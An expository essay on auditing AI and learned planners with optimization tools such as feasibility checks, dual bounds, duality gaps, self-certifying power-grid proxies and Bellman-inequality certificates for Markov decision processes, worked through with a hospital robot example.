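# Auditing AI planners with the diagnostics of optimization solvers

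## Planning problems, solvers and what an audit asks

Mathematical optimization is the study of how to choose the best option that respects a set of limits. For example, a manufacturer might look for the most profitable output from a fixed number of machines, or a haulier for the cheapest set of delivery routes. The user writes down what can vary, what counts as good and which limits apply, and a program called a solver computes the best choice. For the most common classes of problem, a solver can also return evidence about the result, such as an upper bound on how good any other choice could be, how much the result would change if each limit were slightly relaxed or, if no choice meets every limit, a short list of limits that conflict. Analysts have long used such evidence to check plans and to explain them to the people who must act on them.

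Plans now also come from learned systems, such as neural networks that steer robots and language models that draft schedules. These planners usually output a plan without the evidence that a solver's diagnostics would provide. An auditor can try to supply that evidence afterwards by applying the same diagnostics to the finished plan. How well this works depends first on what somebody has written down about the planning problem.

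### A robot with two kinds of errand

Take a hospital robot. Each medicine delivery is worth 5, uses 3 battery units and takes 1 hour. Each sample collection is worth 4, uses 2 battery units and takes 2 hours. The robot has 12 battery units and 8 hours. With x for the number of deliveries and y for the number of collections, the problem reads:

maximize 5x + 4y

subject to 3x + 2y ≤ 12 (battery), x + 2y ≤ 8 (hours), x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

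These two lines are a declared model, which is an objective and constraints written down outside the planner so that anyone can check a plan against them. The decision variables, x and y, are the quantities to choose. The objective, 5x + 4y, scores each plan, and the constraints determine which plans are allowed. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the general form as minimizing f(x) subject to inequalities g(x) ≤ 0 and equalities h(x) = 0, where x can now stand for thousands of variables. The robot's problem fits this form because maximizing a score is the same as minimizing its negative.

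A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. The best feasible plan is two deliveries and three collections, which uses the full battery charge and the whole day. A learned planner proposes three deliveries and one collection instead.

| Plan | Battery (of 12) | Hours (of 8) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 deliveries, 3 collections (best) | 12 | 8 | 22 |
| 4 deliveries, 0 collections | 12 | 4 | 20 |
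| 3 deliveries, 1 collection (proposed) | 11 | 5 | 19 |
| 4 deliveries, 1 collection | 14 | 6 | 24, but not feasible |

The declared model does not refer to how a planner works. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) trace this to planning researcher Drew McDermott's maxim that such models should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning that they describe what an agent can do and leave open how to decide. An auditor needs this separation to check a neural network's plan against the same constraints as a solver's. The model may still represent the hospital poorly. In *Intelligent Mathematical Programming Software*, Chinneck and Greenberg (1999) treat checking for this as a separate task, called validation. They also distinguish a model from its instances, which share the same relations but have different data. If the robot has 13 battery units tomorrow, it will face a new instance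 of the same model.

### What a solver does

The robot's problem is a linear program (LP), in which a linear objective is maximized or minimized under linear constraints. Linear means that the tenth delivery adds 5 to the objective and drains 3 units, just as the first does.

Solvers exploit the geometry of such problems. The robot's feasible plans fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 4), where the first number is deliveries and the second is collections. A linear objective reaches its maximum over the region at a corner. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for LPs, starts at one corner and keeps moving to a neighbouring corner of higher value. From (0, 0), worth 0, it can move to (4, 0), worth 20, and then to (2, 3), worth 22. The other neighbour of (2, 3) is (0, 4), worth only 16, so the method stops. No better plan exists elsewhere, because the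 region is convex (it has no dents or holes) and the objective is linear, so a corner that beats its neighbours is the best plan in the whole region.

Strictly speaking, an LP is the wrong problem, since half a delivery is no use to a ward. A mixed-integer program (MIP) is an optimization problem, usually linear, in which some variables must be whole numbers. With 12 battery units, the best LP plan happens to be whole, so it is also the best whole-number plan. With 13, the best LP plan is 2.5 deliveries and 2.75 collections, worth 23.5. Rounding both numbers up breaks both limits, and rounding both down gives a plan worth only 18. The best whole-number plan is three deliveries and two collections, worth 23.

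The LP is still useful because it is a relaxation of the MIP, an easier problem that allows every plan the MIP allows and more, so no whole-number plan can be worth more than 23.5. Branch and bound, the standard method for MIPs, uses such upper bounds. Since 2.5 deliveries are impossible, the solver splits the problem into one part with at most two deliveries and one with at least three, and solves the relaxation of each. The best plan with at most two deliveries is (2, 3), worth 22, and the best with at least three is (3, 2), worth 23. Both plans use whole numbers, so no further split is needed. Larger problems need far more splits, and the solver saves work by discarding any part whose upper bound is below the value of a plan it has already found. Even so, Dong notes that whole-number decisions usually make the worst-case solution time exponential.

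### The evidence that comes with the plan

At a minimum, a solver reports which limits the plan exhausts and how much of the others remains. For a linear program (LP), it can also report a dual solution, which assigns a shadow price to each constraint. Together, the shadow prices prove a bound on the value of every feasible plan, and each gives the rate at which the best achievable value changes when its limit loosens slightly. A reduced cost gives the amount by which an unused option's value falls short of the value, at those shadow prices, of the resources it would use. When no feasible plan exists, many solvers can isolate an irreducible infeasible subset (IIS), a set of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one of them were removed.

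This evidence varies more between solvers than a textbook suggests. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) presents a software library that collects diagnostics from several solvers. The paper reports that requesting a constraint's dual value can produce an error, an empty value or a misleading zero, depending on the solver. For MIPs, the library does not report the classical sensitivity figures. It reports those of the relaxation instead and labels them as such.

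Some of the evidence comes as certificates, which a simple checker can verify without trusting whatever produced them. Being checkable in this way matters more to an auditor than being complete. The plan (2, 3) is a certificate that the robot can reach a value of 22, because anyone can check the battery use, the hours and the score by hand. It does not certify that 22 is the maximum. That takes a statement about all the other plans, which a dual solution provides. A certificate may still be hard to read. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) remark that certificates for unsolvable planning tasks can be quite complicated and are more useful to designers and debugging tools than to the people who receive the plan.

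Interest in reading solver output is nearly as old as commercial solvers. IBM's manual *An Introduction to Linear Programming* (1964) treats interpreting results as a separate stage of the work, alongside formulation and computation. From the early 1980s, the mathematician Harvey Greenberg built ANALYZE, a program that helped people query a linear program (LP) and its solution, partly in English. Greenberg's *The ANALYZE rulebase for supporting LP analysis* (1996) distinguishes "What if...?" questions, about how the solution changes when some element changes, from "Why...?" questions, about why a value is what it is or why it is not something else, and describes the "Why...?" questions as more frequent. Greenberg doubted that anyone could trace an LP's infeasibility to an irreducible subset of its constraints. The engineer John Chinneck, who worked on models with no solution, bet him a beer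 that it could be done and won. In 1999, Chinneck and Greenberg wrote that most large commercial LP solvers had moved to isolating such subsets, and that the bottleneck was often understanding a solution rather than computing it.

That complaint persists. Fellahi cites 2025 interviews by Lawless and colleagues with fifteen developers of optimization models, who described the solver as a "magical box", trusted but opaque. Fox and colleagues likewise use linear programming as their example of a method that experts understand thoroughly but whose results are hard to explain without appealing to authority. Someone still has to turn a solver's diagnostics into an explanation.

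### Four questions for a plan

An auditor should ask whether the plan obeys the constraints, how far it is from the best plan, why it was produced rather than another and, when there is no plan, why there is none. The last three questions match the categories in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), which sorts the questions that explanations of plans try to answer into those about the goodness of the plan, alternative choices and unsolvability. The first question is needed for a learned planner, though it is almost redundant for a correct solver.

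An auditor can check whether the robot's plan is permitted by substituting it into the constraints. Three deliveries and one collection use 11 of 12 battery units and 5 of 8 hours, so the plan is feasible. This check needs no solver, and the effort it takes hardly depends on how hard the planning problem was.

Measuring how far a plan falls short of the best one is harder, because it depends on plans that nobody has proposed. The robot's plan falls 3 short of the optimum of 22, or about 14 per cent. In a problem this small, the auditor can list all sixteen feasible whole-number plans and find that the robot's plan ranks third. In a realistic problem, the auditor needs either the optimum or a reliable upper bound on it.

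People seem mostly to want answers to contrastive questions, such as "Why this plan and not that one?" In the user study of *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), 89.9% of participants' questions were contrastive "why" questions, which sought the reasons for particular decisions rather than an account of how the planning system works. Fox and colleagues propose answering such questions by running the plan up to the point of disagreement, inserting the action the questioner prefers, letting the planner complete the rest, and comparing the two plans. A good answer shows that the alternative has a flaw or is no better. If a nurse asks why the robot does not make four deliveries and one collection, the flaw is that this plan needs 14 battery units. If the nurse asks why it does not make two deliveries and three collections, no such answer exists, because that plan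 is feasible and worth more, so the question becomes an objection to the robot's plan.

The question about missing plans arises when the demands cannot all be met. Suppose the wards require at least four deliveries and at least one collection. There are enough hours, but the battery cannot supply the 14 units needed, so the problem has no solution. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models*, observe that users of routing software often set conflicting requirements. They also point out that several different repairs may restore feasibility, so diagnosing the conflict does not settle which demand to relax. A learned planner adds a further difficulty, because a network that always outputs some plan will do so even for an impossible request.

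### Where the plan comes from

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. In its common form, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs match examples better or, in reinforcement learning, earn more reward. A language model is a neural network that outputs text piece by piece, and the text may be a plan.

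Many learned planners choose one action at a time instead of outputting a whole plan. Chakraborti and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, and a policy as a mapping from every state to an action. A policy may also map each state to probabilities over actions. With a policy, the robot would check its battery, the clock and the open orders after each errand before picking the next one, so the tally of three deliveries and one collection would exist only at the end of the day. An audit of a policy therefore has to cover situations that have not arisen yet.

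What the diagnostics can do depends on whether the problem has a declared model. When a solver works on a declared model, the same computation produces the plan and the evidence. When a learned planner proposes a plan for a problem that also has a declared model, as with the robot, the evidence has to come from a separate calculation. It is just as strong because, as Chakraborti and colleagues explain, once the model is available, the properties of a solution do not depend on the method that found it. But suppose no model existed outside the network, because the robot had learned from nurses' ratings of past shifts and nobody had ever written down the 5, the 4 or the 12. The network might still produce sensible days, but the auditor would have no constraints to check the plan against and no objective for measuring how far it was from the best.

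### Justification and mechanistic explanation

Even with a declared model, the question "why did the planner choose this?" is ambiguous. Someone asking it may want a justification, which is an argument that the plan is good or permitted under the declared model, whatever caused the planner to choose it. Or they may want a mechanistic explanation, which is an account of the computation that produced the choice.

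Philosophers make a similar distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* imagines a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but that reason plays no part in the ministers' decision. They vote for the tax because they own shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks. In AI research, *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey that defines a justification as an explanation of why a decision is good, which may not explain how the system made it. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) say a justification gives reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable to the people it affects. They find that the EU's data-protection regulation and its AI Act both call for explanations without defining the term,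 and that neither explicitly requires a justification. Justification under a declared model is a narrower notion than theirs, since a patient may reject the model itself, but it has the advantage that a calculation can settle whether a decision is justified in this sense.

The justification for the robot's proposed plan is rather weak. The plan meets both limits and its value is within 3 of the best, but the declared model can't justify it as the right choice because a better plan is available.

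There are several possible mechanistic explanations. The network may have learned to hold one battery unit in reserve; with the remaining 11, three deliveries and one collection is the best whole-number plan. Or it may have learned to repeat the most common schedule in its training data, whatever the battery level. Both mechanisms produce the same plan here, and the same justification fits both. But with 13 battery units, a planner that holds one back would choose two deliveries and three collections, while a planner that repeats the usual schedule would still choose three and one. An auditor who must approve the planner for a year therefore needs to know which mechanism it learned, even though the difference doesn't affect today's plan.

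Behavioural tests like these narrow down the mechanism from outside, while mechanistic interpretability looks for it inside the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires the field's explanations to be causal and falsifiable, among other things. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) shows what this takes, using a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network had learned from reward alone and contained no explicit model of the game. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a chosen quantity off a network's internal activity, to predict for each square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better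 than probes that saw only the board. The researchers then steered the agent into different plans by altering its internal representations, which is evidence that the representations drive the behaviour rather than merely accompany it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reverse-engineers much of how such a network constructs its plan.

Comparable findings in language models are more modest. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found internal features in Qwen-3 models that represent a coming word, such as "accountant", and cause the model to write "an" rather than "a" before it. This ability grows with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. These findings fall far short of a mechanistic account of how a language model arrives at a day's schedule for a robot.

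Even if an auditor can recover an agent's plan, they still have to determine how good it is. A probe can recover the route that a Sokoban agent is about to take, but the auditor has to go back to the written rules of the game to find out whether a shorter route exists.

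## Dual bounds as proof that a plan is close to the best

The robot's proposed plan for the day, with three deliveries and one collection, is worth 19. A dual solution assigns a number to each constraint, and those numbers can bound how much better any other plan could be, so there is no need to list the plans.

### A bound from two prices

Suppose the hospital charged 1.5 per battery unit and 0.5 per hour for the robot's resources. A delivery uses 3 units and 1 hour, which would cost 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, exactly what the delivery is worth. A collection uses 2 units and 2 hours, which would cost 3 + 1 = 4, also exactly what it is worth. No errand is worth more than its resources would cost, so no plan is either. A feasible plan uses at most 12 units and 8 hours, which would cost 12 × 1.5 + 8 × 0.5 = 22. No feasible plan can be worth more than 22, so the proposal is at most 3 below the best.

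The argument works for many other prices. Let u be the price of a battery unit and v the price of an hour, neither of them negative. The prices must also make each errand's resources cost at least what the errand is worth, so that 3u + v ≥ 5 and 2u + 2v ≥ 4. Then every feasible plan (x, y) satisfies:

5x + 4y ≤ (3u + v)x + (2u + 2v)y = u(3x + 2y) + v(x + 2y) ≤ 12u + 8v

The first inequality holds because no errand is worth more than the total price of the resources it uses, and the last holds because the plan stays within both limits. This result is called weak duality. Any prices that meet the conditions are called dual-feasible, and they give an upper bound on the value of every feasible plan. The duality gap is that bound minus the value of a particular plan, here 22 − 19 = 3.

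Prices that are higher than necessary still give a valid bound. At 2 per battery unit and 1 per hour, a delivery's resources cost 7 and a collection's cost 6, so the prices are dual feasible and prove that no plan exceeds 12 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 32. This bound is correct but useless, because it allows for a plan worth 13 more than the proposal when the best plan is worth at most 3 more. Prices that are too low can give a false bound. At 1 and 1, a delivery's resources cost only 4, which breaks the first condition, so a checker can reject these prices with one comparison. The bound they would give, 20, is below what the robot can achieve.

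Finding the prices that give the lowest bound is itself an optimization problem, called the dual problem, which minimizes 12u + 8v subject to the conditions above. Strong duality states that if a linear program (LP) has a best plan, the lowest bound equals that plan's value. The robot's problem suggests why. At the best corner, the objective's coefficients (5, 4) equal 1.5 times the battery coefficients (3, 2) plus 0.5 times the hour coefficients (1, 2), so any move that raised the value would use more of at least one exhausted resource. Other convex problems need an extra condition to guarantee equality, usually Slater's condition, which requires some plan to satisfy the inequality limits with room to spare.

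### Where the missing value went

Subtracting the plan's value from the bound gives an exact account of the gap:

gap = u × (unused battery) + v × (unused hours) + (3u + v − 5)x + (2u + 2v − 4)y

The last two terms measure how much the prices overcharge for the errands in the plan. The table applies the formula to the proposal and the best plan, each with good and poor prices.

| Plan | Prices (battery, hour) | Unused battery | Unused hours | Overcharged errands | Gap |
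|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 deliveries, 1 collection | 1.5, 0.5 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 deliveries, 3 collections | 1.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 deliveries, 1 collection | 2, 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 2 deliveries, 3 collections | 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At the good prices, the proposal loses 1.5 from the battery unit it leaves unused and 1.5 from its three idle hours. Every term in the second row is zero. This is complementary slackness: a feasible plan and dual-feasible prices are both optimal exactly when every leftover resource has a price of zero and the resources used by each errand in the plan are priced at exactly the errand's value. This condition can also be used to find the prices. The best plan includes both kinds of errand, so the resources each kind uses must be priced at exactly its value, and solving 3u + v = 5 and 2u + 2v = 4 gives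 u = 1.5 and v = 0.5.

The itemized loss doesn't show how to improve the plan, though it's easy to misread it that way. The robot has one battery unit and three hours left, but it can't use them for another errand because even a collection needs two battery units. To recover the missing 3, it has to replace a delivery with two collections.

### A check that ignores the planner

The inequality holds for every feasible pair (x, y), whether it came from a solver, a neural network or a nurse's guess, so the bound also works for a learned planner. The auditor checks the plan against the constraints and the prices against their conditions, and doesn't need access to the network's weights or training data.

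The bound also holds regardless of where the prices came from, and the prices often remain valid when the problem changes. The conditions on u and v depend on what each errand uses and is worth, but not on the limits of 12 and 8. If the battery holds 13 units tomorrow, the same prices give a bound of 13 × 1.5 + 8 × 0.5 = 23.5 without new optimization.

However, finding good prices can take as much work as finding the best plan. This hardly matters for a single audit, but operators often use learned planners because a solver is too slow for the number of problems they face. An auditor who runs the solver on every case gives up that speed, so several groups have trained networks to predict the prices as well.

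### Prices from a neural network

A predicted price vector may break the conditions, in which case it proves nothing. *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2024) prevents this with a completion layer, a fixed calculation that takes some prices from the network and fills in the rest so that all the conditions hold. The simplest version requires every decision variable to have a finite range, as most physical quantities do.

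In the robot's problem, the battery and the working day already rule out more than four deliveries or more than four collections, so the auditor can add these caps as constraints without excluding any feasible plan. Suppose a network predicts the bad prices from before, 1 for battery and 1 for hours. These prices value the resources a delivery uses at 1 less than the delivery itself. The completion layer covers the difference with a price of 1 on the cap of four deliveries. The bound becomes 12 + 8 + 4 × 1 = 24, which is valid and only 2 above the optimum. Even if the network priced battery and hours at zero, the completed prices would still give a valid bound of 4 × 5 + 4 × 4 = 36.

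Training needs no solved examples because it directly improves the predicted bound. In Tanneau and Van Hentenryck's tests on LP relaxations of knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable items within several capacity limits), the predicted bounds were off by 0.07% to 1.93% on average, depending on the problem's size, and by 3.31% at worst. On nonlinear production-planning problems, the average errors were similar, but the worst was 21.68%. Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, reports the same pattern for power grids, with typical errors of 0.23% to 0.50% and maxima of about 7% to 14%. The bounds are still valid in these bad cases, but too loose to certify a good plan.

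*Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts* (2026) applies the same principle to matching problems, such as pairing workers with jobs at the lowest total cost. A network predicts prices, a minimum operation makes them dual feasible, and an exact algorithm starts from those prices. A bad prediction slows the algorithm, but the answer is still optimal.

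*Neural Dual Bounds* (Vyas, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the score of the most probable joint setting of many uncertain variables. The method splits the problem into overlapping parts and maximizes each part separately, so the sum of the maxima is never below the best total. A neural network shifts score between neighbouring parts, and its architecture subtracts from one part whatever it adds to the other. Since these shifts cancel for any complete setting, the bound holds even if the network is untrained or adversarial, and "only tightness depends on training."

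### Proxies that certify themselves

A planner that predicts both a plan and prices supplies its own evidence of how close the plan is to the best. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) presents such a planner for economic dispatch, the problem of choosing each generator's output so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost. Its optimization proxy, a learned substitute for a solver, consists of a primal network that predicts the generators' outputs and a dual network that predicts prices. Because the problem minimizes cost, the bounds are reversed. The plan's cost is an upper bound on the lowest possible cost, and the prices give a proven lower bound.

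The certificate requires both predictions to be feasible, which neural networks do not achieve by themselves. In the experiments that Van Hentenryck summarizes, a plain network balanced supply and demand in 0% of test cases on each of six grids. Klamkin and colleagues therefore pass the predicted outputs through a feasibility layer, which adjusts them to satisfy the constraints. If total supply is too low, the layer raises every generator's output by the same fraction of its spare capacity. For example, if two generators produce 30 and 50 megawatts, with maxima of 50 and 100, and demand is 115, they are 35 short and have 70 to spare. Each therefore uses half of its spare capacity, and the outputs become 40 and 75. If supply is too high, the layer lowers the outputs towards their minima in the same way. On the dual side, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck's completion layer makes the prices feasible.

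For each case, the networks predict a plan and prices, and the program computes the duality gap. If the gap is within the user's chosen tolerance, the program returns the plan. Otherwise it discards the prediction and calls a conventional solver. Suppose a plan costs 101 and the prices give a lower bound of 100 on the cost of any plan. Then we know the plan is at most 1% too expensive without having to compute the optimum.

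Klamkin and colleagues trained the two networks together to reduce the duality gap. They also tried a variant that ignores gaps below 1%, so that training concentrates on the cases that would otherwise go to the solver. They tested the system on three models of the European transmission grid, with 240,000 unseen cases for each, as many as in an hourly simulation of one day under 10,000 scenarios. The table gives the speedup over running the solver on every case, for three guaranteed maximum gaps.

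| Grid (number of buses, or connection points) | Training reduces | Speedup at 0.5% | Speedup at 1% | Speedup at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | the whole gap | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
| 1,354 | only the part above 1% | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 | the whole gap | 109 | 333 | 1,673 |
| 2,869 | only the part above 1% | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 | the whole gap | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 | only the part above 1% | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

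On the largest grid, the solver took 711 seconds for the whole batch and the networks took 0.64 seconds. The hybrid's speedup of 925 means it finished in under 0.8 seconds, so it must have sent very few cases to the solver. Tightening the guarantee from 1% to 0.5% raises the hybrid's time to roughly 9 seconds at best, almost all of it spent on cases the networks could not certify. Klamkin and colleagues put the reported speedups of earlier systems that used predictions only to give a solver a head start at 2 to 25 times.

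The speedups depend on the setup, which compares the system on one H200 graphics processor with HiGHS, an open-source solver, on an idealized set of 24 processors. They also leave out training, which took 70 minutes for the largest grid, about as long as the solver would need for six batches of this size. The system therefore suits operators who solve similar problems repeatedly. None of this affects the guarantee. If demand shifted to a pattern unlike the training data, the predictions might get worse and more cases might go to the solver, but every plan the program returned would still be within the tolerance.

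### The worst case over all inputs

The gap certifies one plan at a time. Before deploying a proxy, an operator may also want to know how bad its plans could be across all the demand patterns it might face. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a framework for proving worst-case limits, including the maximum loss relative to the optimum. The method searches for the input on which the neural network performs worst, which requires writing the network as constraints.

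The search is awkward because the loss on each input depends on the best plan for that input, which is found by solving another optimization problem. An earlier formulation added the conditions for optimality as constraints. These include complementary slackness, which requires either a price or a leftover to be zero, and each such requirement adds a yes-or-no variable. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* that these conditions are unnecessary. Their formulation chooses an input and any feasible comparison plan to maximize the cost of the proxy's plan minus the cost of the comparison plan. The maximization picks the lowest-cost comparison plan because that makes the difference largest. This shorter formulation has the same optimum and also covers problems with whole-number variables.

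Finding the worst case is still hard. For a 300-bus grid whose total demand could vary by 5% either way, the search took almost three hours. With a range of 10%, it hit the six-hour limit, as did every search on the 1,354-bus grid. When time ran out on that grid with a 20% range, Chen and colleagues had found a case in which the proxy's plan cost about $0.58 million more than necessary, but they could not rule out a loss of $236 million. Klamkin and colleagues can certify individual plans for the same grid in a fraction of a millisecond because computing the gap for one known demand pattern takes only arithmetic.

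A faster method searches for bad inputs but doesn't prove that it has found the worst. Chen and colleagues repeatedly adjust demand to increase the proxy's estimated loss. To avoid solving a new optimization problem at every step, they estimate the optimal cost from the dual solutions of 50,000 solved cases, which still give valid bounds when only demand changes. On the 300-bus grid with a 1% range, this search found a loss of $562,348 in 7 seconds. The exact method took 166 seconds to establish the maximum of $564,263.

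Klamkin and colleagues conclude from this line of work, including *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues, 2024), that a proxy with an average gap under 1% can have a worst case above 100%. This can happen because a handful of terrible plans barely changes an average over thousands of cases. Klamkin and colleagues also argue that screening proxies by their worst case is too pessimistic, since the hybrid can catch bad plans as they occur. This is convincing where a solver is available and there is time to run it. If the operator must act on the network's plan immediately, the worst case still matters, because detecting a bad plan is little help without a substitute.

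### Narrower intervals with a statistical guarantee

A valid bound may be too loose to be useful. The optimal cost is certain to lie between the dual bound and the plan's cost, but if that interval is wide, the operator can't tell from it whether to keep searching for a better plan. Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence through Conformal Prediction*, narrow the interval with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to set the width of its future intervals. They take past cases with known optimal costs, check where each optimum fell relative to the two bounds, and move the ends of the interval inwards as far as they can while still covering, say, 90% of those cases. They then apply the same adjustment to new cases.

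On a 118-bus grid, accepting 90% coverage cut the average interval width from 0.28% of the optimal cost to 0.10%. On the 1,354-bus grid it fell from 3.9% to 1.0%, although the widths varied a lot between repetitions. The narrower interval can also show that a plan probably has room for improvement, because its upper end may lie below the plan's cost, whereas the certain interval always ends at that cost.

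In exchange, the operator loses the guarantee that the interval contains the optimum. About one interval in ten misses it, and the operator cannot tell which. The 90% coverage is an average over cases drawn independently from the same distribution as the past ones, so it does not apply to a heatwave unlike anything in the data. The average can also hide large differences between kinds of case. In the first version of the method, coverage was only about 50% among the 5% of cases with the tightest original bounds. That version moved the ends of each interval inwards by fixed amounts, so ends that were already close together could cross and leave an empty interval. The improved version sets a minimum width and keeps the original bounds if they are closer together than that. This largely fixes the problem, but Li and colleagues leave stronger guarantees for particular kinds of case to future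 work.

Whether 90% is enough depends on the use. An operator dividing computing time among hundreds of problems can tolerate some misses, but Vyas and colleagues point out that a single false bound may make a branch-and-bound solver discard the part of the problem that contains the optimum.

### What the certificate depends on

A small gap shows that a plan is close to the best only if the plan is feasible. Five collections and no deliveries would take 10 hours, and the robot has only 8. Yet this plan would be worth 20, which is more than the proposal and only 2 below the robot's bound. A value above a valid bound would prove that the plan breaks a constraint, but this value is below the bound, so the auditor can find the problem only by checking the constraints separately.

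The certificate also depends on every choice in the declared model. In Klamkin and colleagues' version of economic dispatch, the limits on transmission lines are soft. A plan may overload a line, but each unit of overload adds a penalty of 150,000 to the objective. This makes feasibility much easier to guarantee, but a plan certified to within 1% of the best may still overload a line slightly, provided the penalty fits within that 1%. An operator who cannot accept any overload would need a different model and a different feasibility layer.

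Convexity mainly affects how small the gap can get. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck's method applies directly only to convex problems. It handles others through convex relaxations, whose bounds may stay above anything a real plan can achieve, as happens with whole-number variables. The robot's two-price argument also doesn't carry over directly to policies that decide step by step, where the bound has to cover everything that might happen later.

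A large gap is ambiguous even in a convex problem, because the gap is the plan's shortfall plus the slack in the bound. At prices of 2 and 1, the robot's best plan has a gap of 10, all of it slack in the bound. A hybrid solver with a tight tolerance would reject that plan, run the solver and get the same plan back. Failing to certify a plan is therefore weak evidence against the planner until someone has improved the prices.

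The gap also doesn't explain why the planner fell short. The itemized loss shows that the missing 3 came from an unused battery unit and three idle hours, but it would be the same whether the network had learned to hold a unit in reserve or was repeating its usual schedule.

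## Certifying policies that decide step by step

Two prices were enough to bound the robot's fixed tally of errands. Under a policy, an action that brings little reward now may lead to a much better situation, so a bound needs prices for the situations the robot can reach as well as for the resources it uses.

### A decision process as a linear program

The usual declared model for such problems is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions do not affect these probabilities. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses the standard score for a policy, the expected discounted return, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

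Suppose a robot can work in either of two wards. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays in ward A. If it moves to ward B, it earns 0 for that step and 2 at every step after that, forever. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. So being in B is worth 20, staying in A forever is worth 10, and moving at once is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, the best available from A.

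A linear program (LP) finds the same answer by looking for the smallest values that no action can beat:

minimize V(A)

subject to V(A) ≥ 1 + 0.9V(A) (stay), V(A) ≥ 0.9V(B) (move), V(B) ≥ 2 + 0.9V(B) (work in B).

Each state-action pair has one constraint. The last constraint requires V(B) to be at least 20. The second then requires V(A) to be at least 18, while the first alone would require only 10.

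The dual of this program has a variable for each state and action, which counts how often the policy takes that action in that state. A visit at step t counts 0.9^t. These discounted visits form the policy's occupancy measure. Writing s for stays, m for moves and b for steps in B, the dual is:

maximize s + 2b

subject to s + m = 1 + 0.9s, b = 0.9m + 0.9b, and s, m, b ≥ 0.

The first equation counts visits to A, where the robot starts once and returns only by staying. The second counts visits to B. Any solution corresponds to a policy that, in each state, picks each action in proportion to its share of the visits to that state.

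| Policy from A | Stays | Moves | Steps in B | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Stay three times, then move | 2.71 | 0.73 | 6.56 | 15.83 | 2.17 |
| Move at once | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 0 |

### A bound on every policy

The constraints of the first program are instances of the Bellman inequality, which requires for every state s and action a that

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (expected V at the next state).

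Suppose a bounded function V satisfies V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] for every state s and action a, where r is the reward, γ < 1 is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Then V(s₀) is an upper bound on the expected discounted return of every policy starting from s₀. Along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the sum [V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] + … equals V(s₀), because the later terms cancel. The inequality makes each bracket at least as large, on average, as the reward collected at that step, so V(s₀) is at least the expected discounted sum of those rewards.

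Subtracting the rewards from the same sum gives the exact difference:

V(s₀) − value of the policy = sum over states and actions of visits × [V(s) − r(s, a) − γ × expected next V]

The bracket is the action's reduced cost. With values of 18 for A and 20 for B, staying in A has a reduced cost of 18 − 1 − 0.9 × 18 = 0.8.

A negative figure would have violated the inequality. The other two actions have reduced costs of zero. Always staying therefore loses 10 × 0.8 = 8, and staying three times before moving loses 2.71 × 0.8 = 2.17, as in the table. Weak duality and complementary slackness apply here as before, but the loss is now broken down by situation and action.

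For a finite MDP, a small program can check the inequality state by state. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, built such a program to check the results of model checkers, the tools engineers use to compute, for example, the probability that a system ever fails. They list programming bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faulty third-party solvers among the reasons these tools can return wrong results. They proved their certificates sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, generated a verified checker from the formalization, and used certificates to confirm the reference results of a standard benchmark set.

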